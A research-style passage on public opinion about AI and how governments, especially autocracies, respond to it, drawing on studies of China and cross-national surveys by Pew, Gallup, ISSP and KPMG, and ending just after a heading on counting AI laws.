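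Rulers can also influence the opinions they collect. Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, showed people in China short videos about a proposed public security law. Nationalist videos supporting the law reduced willingness to send the government critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, from a starting level of about 11%. Critical videos raised it by 6.6 points. A government that promotes nationalist videos and removes critical ones will hear less opposition, and may mistake the effects of its propaganda for public support.

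### Concessions to protesters and voters

Protest sometimes achieves more than comments do. Heurlin uses "responsive authoritarianism" to describe regimes that monitor opposition to their policies and make selective changes when they judge that opposition is especially widespread. They do this to strengthen the state and prevent a revolutionary opposition from forming.

His main examples are farmers who lost land to government projects and city residents whose homes the authorities demolished. After protests, the central government greatly increased compensation for farmers and ordered that homeowners receive the market price. Substitute teachers also had grievances, over benefits, but got no comparable policy. Some provinces set up social security for landless farmers before the central government required it, while others resisted for a decade or more.

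Even very large protests can fail. Heurlin recounts Andrew Mertha's study of the Pubugou dam, where tens of thousands of landless farmers protested about low compensation and had no effect on the project. Campaign groups and journalists had more influence on hydropower policy because they shifted the argument from economic development to the environment and cultural heritage. When protesters did win concessions on land, they mostly won better payment, which made land seizures and demolitions more expensive for the government but didn't end them.

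Many autocracies hold elections that the ruling party is sure to win, and these can also reveal discontent. Michael Miller's *Elections, Information, and Policy Responsiveness in Autocratic Regimes* (2015) found that after unexpectedly bad results, ruling parties tended to spend more on education and welfare and less on the military. This is some of the best evidence that autocracies change national priorities in response to the public, since it covers many countries and measures spending. It offers little evidence about China, which has no national elections.

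### Three countries on one scale

None of these studies shows whether autocracies respond less than democracies do. Researchers would have to measure both in the same way, which they have rarely done. Köhler, Matsusaka and Wu (2023) did so in *Street-level responsiveness of city governments in China, Germany, and the United States*. They sent almost identical letters to the mayor's office in more than 6,000 cities across the three countries, asking how to start a factory there. Chinese cities answered 36% of the letters, German cities 37% and American cities 23%, even though American cities got a second letter if they hadn't replied within a week.

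Elections don't seem to have made much difference here. If officials replied to win votes for the mayor, cities where more people vote should reply more often, but Köhler and colleagues found no such pattern in Germany or the United States. German cities favoured citizens over foreigners by 11 percentage points and American cities by 16, while Chinese cities treated them alike. This gap could reflect the need for votes in the two democracies, but it could equally reflect the attitudes of the staff, since Germans and Americans were also more likely than Chinese people to say in a survey that immigrants had a bad effect on their country.

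A question about business permits is very different from a demand for new policy, and three countries are too few to isolate the effect of elections. But the results are evidence against the assumption that officials in autocracies ignore the public because nobody can vote against their bosses.

Another part of the experiment is more relevant to AI. Each letter described one of two factories, chosen at random: one would make construction materials, and the other would recycle waste with green technology. Chinese cities were 9 percentage points less likely to answer if the factory was green. In the two democracies, the gap was 3 to 5 points and borderline statistically significant. Yet 68% of Chinese respondents to the World Values Survey said protecting the environment should take priority over creating jobs. Köhler and colleagues think pressure from above for economic growth may have outweighed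 other considerations.

The researchers also sent some of the Chinese letters before the National Congress and the rest afterwards. The congress is held every five years, and superiors decide on promotions around that time. The reply rate for green factories was 5 points higher before the congress, while the rate for ordinary factories barely differed. By then, China's top leaders were stressing environmental protection in their speeches. The most likely explanation is that local officials followed their superiors' priorities, favouring growth overall but shifting slightly towards the environment when promotions were at stake.

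### What to expect for AI

Almost all of this evidence comes from China, which may not be typical. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its government may be unusually sensitive to citizens' demands and unusually good at collecting them. A poorer autocracy might fear protest just as much but have no system for noticing discontent before people protest. The evidence also mostly concerns local services, while the main decisions about AI are national and involve military power and competition with other states. Officials who help citizens with benefit claims may have no say in those decisions.

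Within those limits, the evidence fits the idea that autocracies respond more to grievances that could cause protests than to vague unease about AI. Taxi drivers who lose fares to driverless cars, for example, live in the same city, know one another and can block a road. If autocrats treat AI as they have treated land, they will compensate the drivers or slow the rollout in that city, but keep promoting driverless cars elsewhere.

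Local officials will probably also follow their leaders' priorities on AI even when the public disagrees. They will try to attract AI firms while leaders want growth, and shift their attention to safety if leaders begin to stress it. An autocracy could therefore adopt strict AI rules, such as those China has imposed on some services, without a change in public opinion.

Fear of unrest could also lead a government to silence people who are worried about AI. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research finding that Chinese censors mainly target discussion of collective action and are more tolerant of criticism. Someone who complained online about losing a job to AI might then get a helpful answer, while censors would delete a call for everyone in the same position to meet outside the company's office.

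## Surveys of concern about AI across countries

Large international surveys seem to disagree about how worried people are about AI. In 2025, Pew found more people mainly concerned than mainly excited about AI in 23 of 25 countries. The Economics Observatory notes that the exceptions were Israel and South Korea. In 2026, Gallup surveyed 37 countries with Microsoft. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of them.

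Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. Across those countries, a median of 37% were mainly concerned about AI and 41% were equally concerned and excited, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). The medians in 2025 were 34% and 42%. Pew added countries between the two surveys, so the medians don't show that worry rose by three points, but *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) does report growing concern in some places. Pew and Gallup got different results in the same year mainly because they measured different things, not because world opinion turned around.

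### How the question changes the answer

Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. (This wording is from the American questionnaire published by Pew Research Center (2026).) Someone who likes AI translation but fears for their job will naturally choose "equally concerned and excited", which was the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries surveyed in 2025.

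If a poll doesn't offer a middle answer, people in the middle have to give a different one, and their answers can reverse the result. In Germany, Pew found that 29% were mainly concerned, 53% were in the middle and 17% were mainly excited. If Pew had made the middle group choose, and 33 of those 53 points had gone to excitement and 20 to concern, excitement would have led by 50% to 49% with no change in Germans' views of AI.

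In the United States, however, concern would still have led by 50% to 48% if the 38% in the middle had all joined the 10% who were mainly excited. Concern would also have stayed ahead in Italy and Brazil. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys of Americans, all of which found more negative than positive views. When pollsters offered a middle answer, few people gave a positive one. Only 9% did so in Pew's latest survey and 9% in Gallup's American survey, so Gallup doesn't always find more optimism than Pew.

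Other surveys ask about good and bad feelings separately. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth in a yearly series, covers 32 countries and finds that almost as many people are nervous about AI as are excited about it, and that many are both. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 59% of people worldwide said in 2025 that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, while 52% said the products made them nervous. These shares add up to 111%, so at least 11% of people must have given both answers, and the same public could accurately be described as optimistic or anxious.

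People may also feel differently about AI in their own lives and AI in the world. Gallup noticed this in its 37-country survey and called it the "Paradox of the Worried West". *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future. Polling by the company Public First in 2026 shows a similar pattern. The Next Web reports that Americans' feelings about AI were still slightly more positive than negative, but when Public First asked whether AI would make society better or worse, people in the United States and Canada gave the most negative answers (GZERO Media, 2026). The question about society is probably more useful for studying policy, because people can enjoy using a product and still want the government to regulate it.

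The choice of countries explains only part of the difference between Pew's and Gallup's results. Sixteen of Pew's 25 countries in 2025 were rich. Gallup seems to have included more places where AI is still unfamiliar, since on average 57% of the people it surveyed had never used AI, according to ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). But Pew found more concern than excitement even in the nine poorer countries it surveyed. Concern led by only three points in India and four in Nigeria, where a slightly different question might have reversed the result, but it led by 14 points in Kenya and 18 in Indonesia.

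Survey results also depend on who answers. Brazil had one of the highest levels of concern in Pew's survey, at 48%, yet it was among the four most positive countries in Public First's poll, and Ipsos finds Latin Americans more excited than Europeans. Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face, while Ipsos works mostly online. Pew's data suggest that this could matter a lot, because in many countries people who are online almost constantly are less worried. In Greece, 20% of them were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of everyone else. Online polls that miss people who are rarely online will therefore tend to understate concern, especially in countries with many such people.

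### Concern in 25 countries

Pew's 2025 survey is useful for comparing countries because it asked national samples everywhere the same question. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025. It asked 3,605 Americans about trust in March and a separate group of 5,023 about their feelings in June. The table gives the results from Poushter and colleagues as percentages of adults. "Heard a lot" means people had heard or read a lot about AI, and "trust" means they had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively.

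| Country | Mainly concerned | Equally both | Mainly excited | Heard a lot | Trust | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 44 | Online or phone |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 45 | 37 | Phone |
| Australia | 49 | 38 | 13 | 44 | 65 | Mostly online |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 22 | 36 | Face to face |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 | 34 | 22 | Phone |
| Canada | 45 | 45 | 9 | 41 | 64 | Phone |
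| Britain | 39 | 46 | 13 | 41 | 57 | Phone |
| Argentina | 39 | 41 | 13 | 24 | 33 | Face to face |
| Spain | 39 | 38 | 19 | 30 | 55 | Phone |
| Poland | 37 | 42 | 15 | 34 | 53 | Phone |
| Mexico | 35 | 47 | 13 | 19 | 50 | Face to face |
| France | 35 | 49 | 15 | 52 | 47 | Phone |
| Netherlands | 34 | 48 | 16 | 46 | 68 | Phone |
| Hungary | 33 | 47 | 18 | 38 | 56 | Phone |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | 18 | 74 | Face to face |
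| Kenya | 31 | 43 | 17 | 12 | 54 | Face to face |
| Sweden | 31 | 45 | 22 | 46 | 55 | Phone |
| South Africa | 30 | 42 | 18 | 30 | 64 | Face to face |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 51 | 70 | Phone |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 53 | 41 | Phone |
| Turkey | 26 | 35 | 19 | 19 | 60 | Face to face |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 17 | 46 | Face to face |
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 36 | 72 | Face to face |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 14 | 89 | Face to face |
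| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 21 | 55 | Phone |

The rows omit the share of people who didn't answer, which was large in some countries. About a quarter of Indians didn't answer the question about their feelings, perhaps because fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. Of all Indians surveyed, 19% were mainly concerned, but the share rises to about 26% among those who answered. Making this correction for every country could change a ranking based on the first column.

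Rich countries in the table were only slightly more worried than poorer ones on this question. The average was 36% in the 16 high-income countries and 32% in the other nine, and countries varied widely within both groups. Wealth makes more difference when pollsters ask about particular fears.

### Different fears

Although South Koreans report low general concern about AI, roughly seven in ten or more told Pew in 2026 that they expected it to cost jobs over the next 20 years, about the same share as in Australia and the United States. They may think the benefits will be worth it, or they may see the losses as unavoidable and not worth worrying about. Either way, the question about general concern would be a poor guide to what they expect.

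Americans were the third most pessimistic public about AI's effect on jobs, according to *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (TechSpot, 2026). In June 2026, 71% expected fewer jobs, 5% expected more, 10% expected little difference, and 14% weren't sure. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that this pessimism is more common in high-income than in middle-income countries. People in richer countries also worry more that AI will widen economic inequality.

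The people who fear for jobs aren't always those most worried about AI in general. In Canada, France and Sweden, adults aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI in 2025. But in the 2026 survey, younger people in the same three countries were more fearful about jobs than older people. A government that listened mostly to older voters might therefore hear a lot of unease about AI but very little about entry-level jobs.

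The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a long-running collaboration of research institutions, asked people in 29 countries how worried they were that "in the next 10 years" machines, computer programmes and AI would take over many human jobs. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed about 42,000 answers in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*. On average, 60% of people were very or somewhat worried. The share ranged from about 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, and was 68% in the United States. Because the question covers machines and ordinary software as well as AI, these figures also count people who were worried about factory robots.

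Comparing countries in the ISSP figures requires some care, because national teams collected the data between late 2022 and early 2026. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so some people may have answered before they had heard of it, and others after three years of using chatbots. Survey methods also varied by country. Two countries close together in the ranking might easily swap places if researchers surveyed both in the same month.

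The same researchers found that, on average, 57% of people were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car and about half with robots performing surgery. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and driverless cars but close to the average on surgery. Japanese and South Korean people were more comfortable than most with both cars and surgery. A government deciding whether to allow robotaxis would find these answers more useful than a general measure of concern about AI.

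Evidence on other fears is less comparable across countries. The Economics Observatory lists jobs, effects on human skills, privacy and the spread of inaccurate information among the common worries. In Public First's poll, people's main fears were losing jobs, losing human control over advanced AI, and misuse by bad actors. According to GZERO Media, many described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. These lists show that the fears are widespread, but finding out whether the French fear misinformation more than Indonesians do would require asking the same question in both countries.

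Different policies address different fears about AI, so it is important to separate the fears. Retraining or slower adoption might help with jobs, and taxes and benefits with inequality. Labels on AI-generated videos might reduce misinformation. Safety tests and limits on the most capable systems are meant to prevent loss of control, and restrictions on police use of facial recognition would limit surveillance. A government can adopt any one of these policies without the others, and it might have its own reasons for its choice. For example, a ruler who wants to control what people read online has a motive to act against false AI-generated news, but may also be the main customer for surveillance systems.

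If many people in a country tell Pew they are concerned about AI in general, and the government then passes a law on deepfakes, it's hard to say whether it was responding to public concern. It may have dealt with the fear that was easiest to address. Fear of surveillance is especially hard to study, because the people with the most reason to fear it also have reason not to tell a pollster.

### Disagreement within countries

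Bautista and colleagues also found that only about 5 to 7% of the variation in people's answers lies between countries. The rest lies between people who live in the same country. This measure makes even large national differences look small, so where someone lives may still matter.

Suppose 50% of people are worried in one country and 70% in another of the same size. If each worried person scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, the average score across both countries is 0.6, and the variance, which measures how spread out the scores are, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each country's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between the countries is 0.1² = 0.01. Although the countries are 20 points apart, the difference between them accounts for only about 4% of the total variance. The same calculation for Finland and the Philippines, which are 39 points apart on jobs, gives 16%.

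Bautista and colleagues used a statistical model instead of this arithmetic, but reached much the same conclusion. National differences can be big enough to turn a worried minority into a worried majority, which matters a lot if governments follow majorities. But no country's public is unanimous about AI. Even in the Philippines, nearly one person in five isn't worried about jobs.

Concern about AI can differ more within a country than between countries. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI in 2025, compared with 18% of those under 35, a gap of 41 points that is larger than the one between the United States and South Korea. In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned. A government that seems to ignore the national average may be following a group whose votes it needs.

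Patterns across countries can also be the reverse of patterns among people within them. In many of the countries Pew surveyed in 2025, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Moira Fagan, one of Pew's researchers, links the fear of job loss in rich countries to greater awareness of AI there. These findings could both be true, since people in rich and poor countries differ in many ways besides awareness. But national averages alone don't show that people become more worried as they learn about AI.

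### How much AI matters to people

None of the questions described so far measures salience, since none asks people to weigh AI against prices, crime or health care. Most people in Public First's poll seemed to regard AI as the most important technology in the world, but this only compares AI with other technologies and doesn't show that it would affect anyone's vote.

The share of people who have heard a lot about AI roughly indicates how much the issue could matter to voters, because few people will base their vote on something they have barely heard of. Brazil and the United States had nearly the same level of concern in 2025, but 47% of Americans had heard a lot about AI, compared with 22% of Brazilians. Since 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned, at least 26% were concerned without having heard a lot. They made up more than half of concerned Brazilians and probably weren't following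 the subject closely. A Brazilian politician could therefore ignore public concern about AI more safely than an American one.

People often hear about an issue without caring about it, so awareness is only a loose upper limit on how many people care about AI. A larger share of people had heard a lot about AI in Japan than in any other country surveyed, but only 28% of Japanese people were mainly concerned. Lippert found that awareness was growing by 2026, so AI could become salient in more countries. To find out whether it has, pollsters would need to include AI as an option when they ask people about the most important issues facing their country, and do so in many countries at once.

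### Trust in regulators

People who are worried about AI don't necessarily want their own government to deal with it. Across the 25 countries in the table, publics with more trust in their country to regulate AI tend to be less worried about it (a correlation of about −0.5). Trust may reassure people, or people who like AI may see less need for regulation and so be easily satisfied. A strong economy may also make people more positive about both AI and the government.

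Australians and Greeks were about equally worried about AI, but 65% of Australians trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 22% of Greeks. An Australian government that promised strict rules might therefore get more credit for it than a Greek government would. Greeks were more inclined to trust the European Union, at 38%. Indians had the most trust in their own country to regulate AI, at 89%, including 71% who had a lot of trust. A public that trusting puts little pressure on its government to adopt any particular policy.

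In most of the countries Pew surveyed in 2025, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. A change of government could therefore change the level of trust even if AI policy stayed the same, so rising trust is poor evidence that a government has responded to its public.

In a 2025 Pew survey, the median share of people who trusted the EU to regulate AI was 53% across the countries surveyed, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. In 2026, Pew asked the question in seven middle-income countries, where the medians were 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. The 2025 survey covered mostly rich countries, so the difference doesn't show that trust in China rose over the year. Even in 2025, 79% of Nigerians trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 7% of Japanese people.

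These answers partly reflect what people think of China, the United States and the EU in general. Pew found that people with a favourable view of one of them were more likely to trust it on AI. Few people have probably compared Chinese and European AI rules, so their trust in China is weak evidence that they support its kind of regulation.

### The missing autocracies

Neither Pew's 2025 survey nor the ISSP's, which covered 29 countries, included China, Russia, Iran or any of the Gulf monarchies. Both surveys included India, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, and Pew's also included Turkey, but opposition parties still compete for power in India and Turkey. Pew's 2026 survey added countries such as Bangladesh, Pakistan and Singapore.

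Polls in one-party states have found a lot of optimism about AI. Vietnam ranked second to Nigeria in Public First's poll for belief that AI would be good for society, and Stanford HAI groups China with Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore among the most optimistic countries. Most of their neighbours are optimistic too, so the optimism may reflect Asia's fast-growing economies more than one-party rule. Some respondents may also have hidden their real views, which would inflate the figures. The accounting firm KPMG's survey of 47 countries includes more autocracies, which allows a direct comparison with democracies.

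## Surveys compared by regime: democracy and reported concern about AI

People in less democratic countries tend to accept and trust AI more. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) found this by comparing survey averages from 47 countries with the countries' democracy scores. Living under a less democratic government might make people more accepting of AI, but the pattern could also come from differences in income, from the kind of people who answer online surveys, or from people hiding their opinions.

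The survey data come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. The study surveyed 48,340 adults online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with just over 1,000 in each country. Unlike Pew's 2025 survey, it included China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Each person answered questions about one randomly chosen kind of AI: generative AI, medical AI, AI used in hiring, or AI in general.

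Kiss and Rosa-García used each country's average on three measures. Acceptance comes from a single question about how far people accept or approve of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Perceived trustworthiness runs from 1 to 7 and combines nine statements, such as that AI systems produce accurate output. Trust also runs from 1 to 7 and combines seven items about people's willingness to rely on AI or share information with it. None of these measures covers worry about AI or which policies people want. Other researchers have studied policy preferences with a conjoint experiment in seven countries.

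### How strong the link is

A chart can show each country as a dot, with its 2024 EIU democracy score along the bottom and its average acceptance of AI up the side. A regression finds the straight line that best fits the dots. The line's slope, called the coefficient, is the difference in acceptance associated with one extra point of democracy. If researchers add controls, which are other facts about the countries, the coefficient is that difference among countries that are alike in those respects.

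Kiss and Rosa-García used two sets of controls. One covered the share of women, average age, education and income per head. The other covered AI literacy, meaning how much people said they knew about AI, how well they thought they could use it, and how many had some training in it.

| Measure | No controls | Population and income | AI literacy | All controls | Five-point rise in democracy, all controls |
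|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance (1–5) | −0.133 | −0.066 | −0.034* | −0.046 | −0.23 |
| Trustworthiness (1–7) | −0.173 | −0.104 | −0.068 | −0.068 | −0.34 |
| Trust (1–7) | −0.179 | −0.093* | −0.051 | −0.044* | −0.22* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Without controls, a country that scores five points higher on democracy scores about 0.67 lower on acceptance, which is two-thirds of the step from "moderately" to "highly". With all the controls, the difference shrinks to 0.23. Given the standard error, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.41, so the link might be trivial or fairly important. For comparison, average acceptance was 3.8 in China and 2.7 in the United States.

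The full model also uses 11 predictors to explain only 47 country averages, or about four countries per predictor, and Kiss and Rosa-García acknowledge that they couldn't add many more predictors. With so few countries, the coefficients can depend heavily on which controls are included.

### Checks on the result

The pattern was much the same when Kiss and Rosa-García replaced the EIU's scores with those of Freedom House or V-Dem. Because some evidence suggests that AI itself weakens democracy, they also tried EIU scores from 2017 and got similar results. That makes it unlikely that the recent spread of AI produced the link by making countries less democratic. But democracy scores usually change slowly, so older scores can't rule out a long-standing cause of both democracy and attitudes to AI, such as a country's history or religion. When they controlled for how individualist each country's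 culture is, the coefficients for acceptance and trustworthiness stayed negative and significant, though the sample fell to 42 countries.

The most informative check removed China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and the coefficients became more negative. With all controls, acceptance went from −0.046 to −0.068 and trustworthiness from −0.068 to −0.098. People in the four autocracies therefore accept AI somewhat less than the trend in the other countries would predict. Most of the remaining 43 countries are democracies by the EIU's classification, so the result is largely about differences among democracies and can't show what happens to opinion when a country stops holding competitive elections.

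Democracy also overlaps with economic development. People in the 17 emerging economies scored 0.51 points higher on acceptance than people in rich countries. When Kiss and Rosa-García controlled for democracy scores, that gap fell by about 35%, to 0.34. The gaps in trustworthiness and trust fell by about 42% and 45%. If Hungary, Poland and Romania are counted as rich rather than emerging, democracy explains less of the gap, 29% to 35%. Development also explains part of the link with democracy, since adding emerging status to the model reduces the democracy coefficients by 36% to 47%. These results alone aren't enough to tell which of the two matters more.

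### Acceptance and worry

Accepting AI and worrying about it are different, so these results do not show that people in democracies are more worried. Gillespie and colleagues found that 84% of people in emerging economies accepted AI at least moderately, compared with 65% in rich countries, but nearly equal shares (78% and 79%) were at least moderately concerned about its risks. Someone might use an AI doctor because no human doctor is nearby and still worry about who sees their medical records.

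People in the four autocracies were slightly less concerned about risks, averaging about 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.5 in the other 13 emerging economies and 3.4 in rich countries. Colombians, at 3.8, were more concerned than Americans or Britons, at 3.4. So people in emerging democracies combine high acceptance of AI with at least as much concern as people in rich democracies.

The gap was larger on the question about feeling worried. In rich countries, 64% felt at least moderately worried about AI, compared with 56% in emerging economies and 43% in China. But a majority of people were worried in almost every country, and worry often went with optimism.

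### Income, age and training

Acceptance of AI tends to be lower in richer countries, but Gillespie and colleagues found that people who placed themselves in a high income group were about twice as likely to trust AI as those who placed themselves in a low one. Being well off doesn't seem to make a person wary of AI, so something else about rich countries must explain their lower acceptance.

Economic growth is a plausible explanation for the difference between regimes. Kiss and Rosa-García controlled for income per head, but not for how fast it had been rising. People whose lives have improved alongside new technology might expect AI to improve them further. AI may also offer more to people who have less access to services. In emerging economies, 82% said they had seen or experienced benefits from AI, compared with 65% in rich countries. If those benefits are real, they give people there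 a reason to accept AI that is unrelated to their system of government.

Age explains less. Younger people are more willing to trust AI (51% of those under 35, compared with 38% of those aged 55 and over), and emerging economies have younger populations. But both studies still found their main differences after adjusting for age and education.

AI training is harder to interpret. Half of people in emerging economies had some AI training, compared with about a third in rich countries, and training is associated with much higher trust. Adding AI literacy to the model shrinks the democracy coefficient for acceptance from −0.133 to −0.034. Training may make people comfortable with AI, or people who already like AI may sign up for training. And if less democratic governments promote AI training more heavily, controlling for it removes one of the ways they influence opinion, so the smaller coefficient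 would understate the regime's effect.

### Trust in government and state media

Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to unexplained decisions from their government may mind unexplained decisions from AI less. They also suggest that people who defer to authority accept what it introduces, and that people tend to defend the system they live under. They didn't test any of these ideas directly.

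Confidence in institutions would be a simpler explanation. In a model by Gillespie and colleagues, the strongest predictor of trust in AI combined belief that current safeguards are adequate with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. Its weight was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for concern about risks. This predictor may partly measure trust in AI itself, since someone who trusts AI will probably also trust the people who run it.

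Norway fits this explanation well. It is one of the world's most democratic countries, but most Norwegians are confident in their government's use of AI, and 54% are willing to trust AI, the highest share in any rich country. But trust in government alone can't explain the gap between rich and emerging economies. In emerging economies, 65% of respondents had at least moderate confidence in the government's use of AI, compared with 58% in rich ones. The difference was larger for big technology companies, at 84% compared with 64%.

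State media might also make people more favourable to AI, and Fisman, Li and Miao's experiment with videos about a Chinese law showed that propaganda can discourage criticism. Neither Gillespie and colleagues nor Kiss and Rosa-García measured what people had seen in the news, but changes in worry over time provide some indirect evidence. Gillespie and colleagues had asked the same question about worry in 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Chinese people then averaged 2.6 on a five-point scale, the same as Americans and Britons. By the end of 2024, the average had risen to 3.0 in the United States and 2.9 in Britain but fallen to 2.4 in China, the only one of the 17 countries where it fell.

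China was an autocracy in both years, so its type of government can't explain the change by itself. Favourable coverage, good experiences with Chinese AI products, or new rules that reassured people could also explain it. In the 2024 survey, 49% of Chinese people knew of a law or policy on AI in their country, compared with an average of 17%, and 69% thought current safeguards were adequate. If the rules did reassure people, low worry was partly a result of policy, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the cause.

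### Who answers, and how

Online surveys over-represent graduates and city dwellers in many poorer countries. University graduates made up 87% of the Indian sample, 82% of the Egyptian and 76% of the Chinese, compared with 50% of the British. Chinese, Egyptian and Nigerian respondents were also more urban than their countries' populations. Across the whole survey, 52% of graduates trust AI, compared with 39% of other respondents, so these samples probably make people in emerging economies look keener on AI than they are.

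By a rough calculation, correcting the sample would lower the share of Indians willing to trust AI by about 10 points, from 76% to 66%, if only one Indian adult in ten is a graduate and the gap between graduates and others in India is the same 13 points. The corrected share would still be well above Norway's 54%.

This correction can't account for people who are missing from the sample altogether. An Indian without a degree who belongs to an online survey panel may have little in common with a farm labourer who is never online. Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for education, and Kiss and Rosa-García controlled for it, but both had answers only from people who were online. Pew also found fairly low concern in India and Nigeria, where it interviewed people face to face, which is some reassurance. Pew's 2025 data provide no such check for China or the Gulf states.

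People in some countries are also more inclined to agree with any statement in a survey. In the UAE, 57% agreed that AI regulation was needed and a majority agreed that there was too much of it, so at least 7% agreed with both. Those two views are hard to reconcile, though not strictly contradictory. With all controls, the link with democracy was strongest for trustworthiness, the measure built from agree-or-disagree statements, so this tendency to agree may have inflated that link.

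Differences in how people use a rating scale probably aren't the main explanation. If people in emerging economies simply gave higher ratings to everything, they would have reported much more concern about risks as well as more acceptance, and they didn't. These differences could still account for some of the small coefficient that remains after controls.

### Hidden opinions

Researchers have measured preference falsification in China with list experiments like the one Meng, Pan and Yang used on officials. They compare the results with answers to direct questions and use the difference to estimate how many people are hiding their views.

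Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 people in China online in 2018. When asked directly, 90.4% said they trusted the central government, but a list experiment, which asks indirectly, put the figure at 76.7%. The gap was 13.7 points for the central government and 5.3 points for local government. It was largest, at 22.6 points, for the recent decision to remove presidential term limits. Almost 60% of those who took a side supported that decision when asked directly, compared with an estimated 37% in the list experiment.

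Other researchers have found very different gaps. Nicholson and Huang cite gaps in trust in the central government or national leaders ranging from 4 points, in face-to-face interviews in 2012–13, to 28 points, in an online survey. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, describes a list experiment in which support for Xi Jinping fell from about 95% to between 65% and 70%. These studies differ in their questions, years and samples, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences. Truex thinks that expressed support is almost certainly inflated, but that the party still has broad support. He notes that no study has yet combined a good national sample with a valid technique for sensitive questions.

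The disagreement may also come from the method. A list experiment is accurate only if people believe it protects them. Someone who thinks the authorities are monitoring the survey might hide their view even in a list, which would make the gap too small.

Refusing to answer is another sign of discomfort. Truex and Xiaoxiao Shen estimate that about 10% of Chinese citizens aren't comfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime in surveys. Non-response is higher among women, rural people and those with less education. Rural and less educated people are also scarce in online panels, so their opinions may be missing both because few are asked and because those asked are less likely to answer.

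Questions about AI are probably less sensitive than questions about Xi Jinping. The gaps Nicholson and Huang found grow as questions get closer to the top leadership, and saying you worry about medical AI doesn't criticise any leader. If the gap for AI were as small as the one for local government, about 48% of Chinese people would be worried instead of 43%, still far below the 64% in rich countries. For the difference to disappear, people in China would have to hide worry about AI almost as often as they hid opposition to ending the term limit.

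Other answers in the survey also suggest that Chinese respondents weren't just giving the approved view. Job loss was their top or joint-top concern about AI, as in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, and autocrats have most reason to fear that kind of grievance. Between 2022 and 2024, Chinese people also became less willing to rely on AI and less likely to see it as trustworthy. People who were afraid to criticise AI would probably have hidden those views too.

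Neither fear of answering honestly nor state propaganda can explain the overall link with democracy, because that link gets stronger without the four countries where people have most reason to be afraid. Either could still distort the figures for a particular autocracy, especially on questions about the government's own conduct, which are riskier to answer than questions about AI. The 69% of Chinese people who call AI safeguards adequate, for example, are judging the state. If people overstate their approval of the safeguards as much as they overstate their trust in the central government, the true figure is about 55%. Questions about AI could also become riskier if leaders tie their reputations to it, since doubts about the technology would then sound like doubts about them.

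### When low concern matches permissive policy

Suppose a survey finds that only 40% of people in an autocracy are worried about AI, and the government leaves AI companies mostly unregulated. This match between policy and opinion doesn't prove that the government responded to the public, because state media may have promoted AI until opinion followed policy. The match may also exist only in the survey, if 55% of people are actually worried but enough of them kept quiet.

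Democracies have this problem too, since their leaders also try to persuade people. But voters there can usually hear from an opposition, and they have less to fear from answering a pollster honestly. A match between low concern and light regulation is therefore weaker evidence of responsiveness in Saudi Arabia than in Norway, even if the survey figures are identical.

Researchers could learn more by asking about AI both directly and through list experiments in several autocracies, with samples that include people who are rarely online. They would also need to repeat the questions before and after the official message changes. If worry fell soon after state media began to praise AI, while policy stayed the same, it would be hard to argue that the government had been following its public.

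## Policy records: what governments put first on AI

Testing whether AI policy follows public opinion requires careful measures of both, but researchers have no agreed way to measure policy. They can count laws, code the text of national strategies, track public spending, or score the legal duties that governments place on AI companies. A country can look strict on one measure and lax on another.

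### Counting laws

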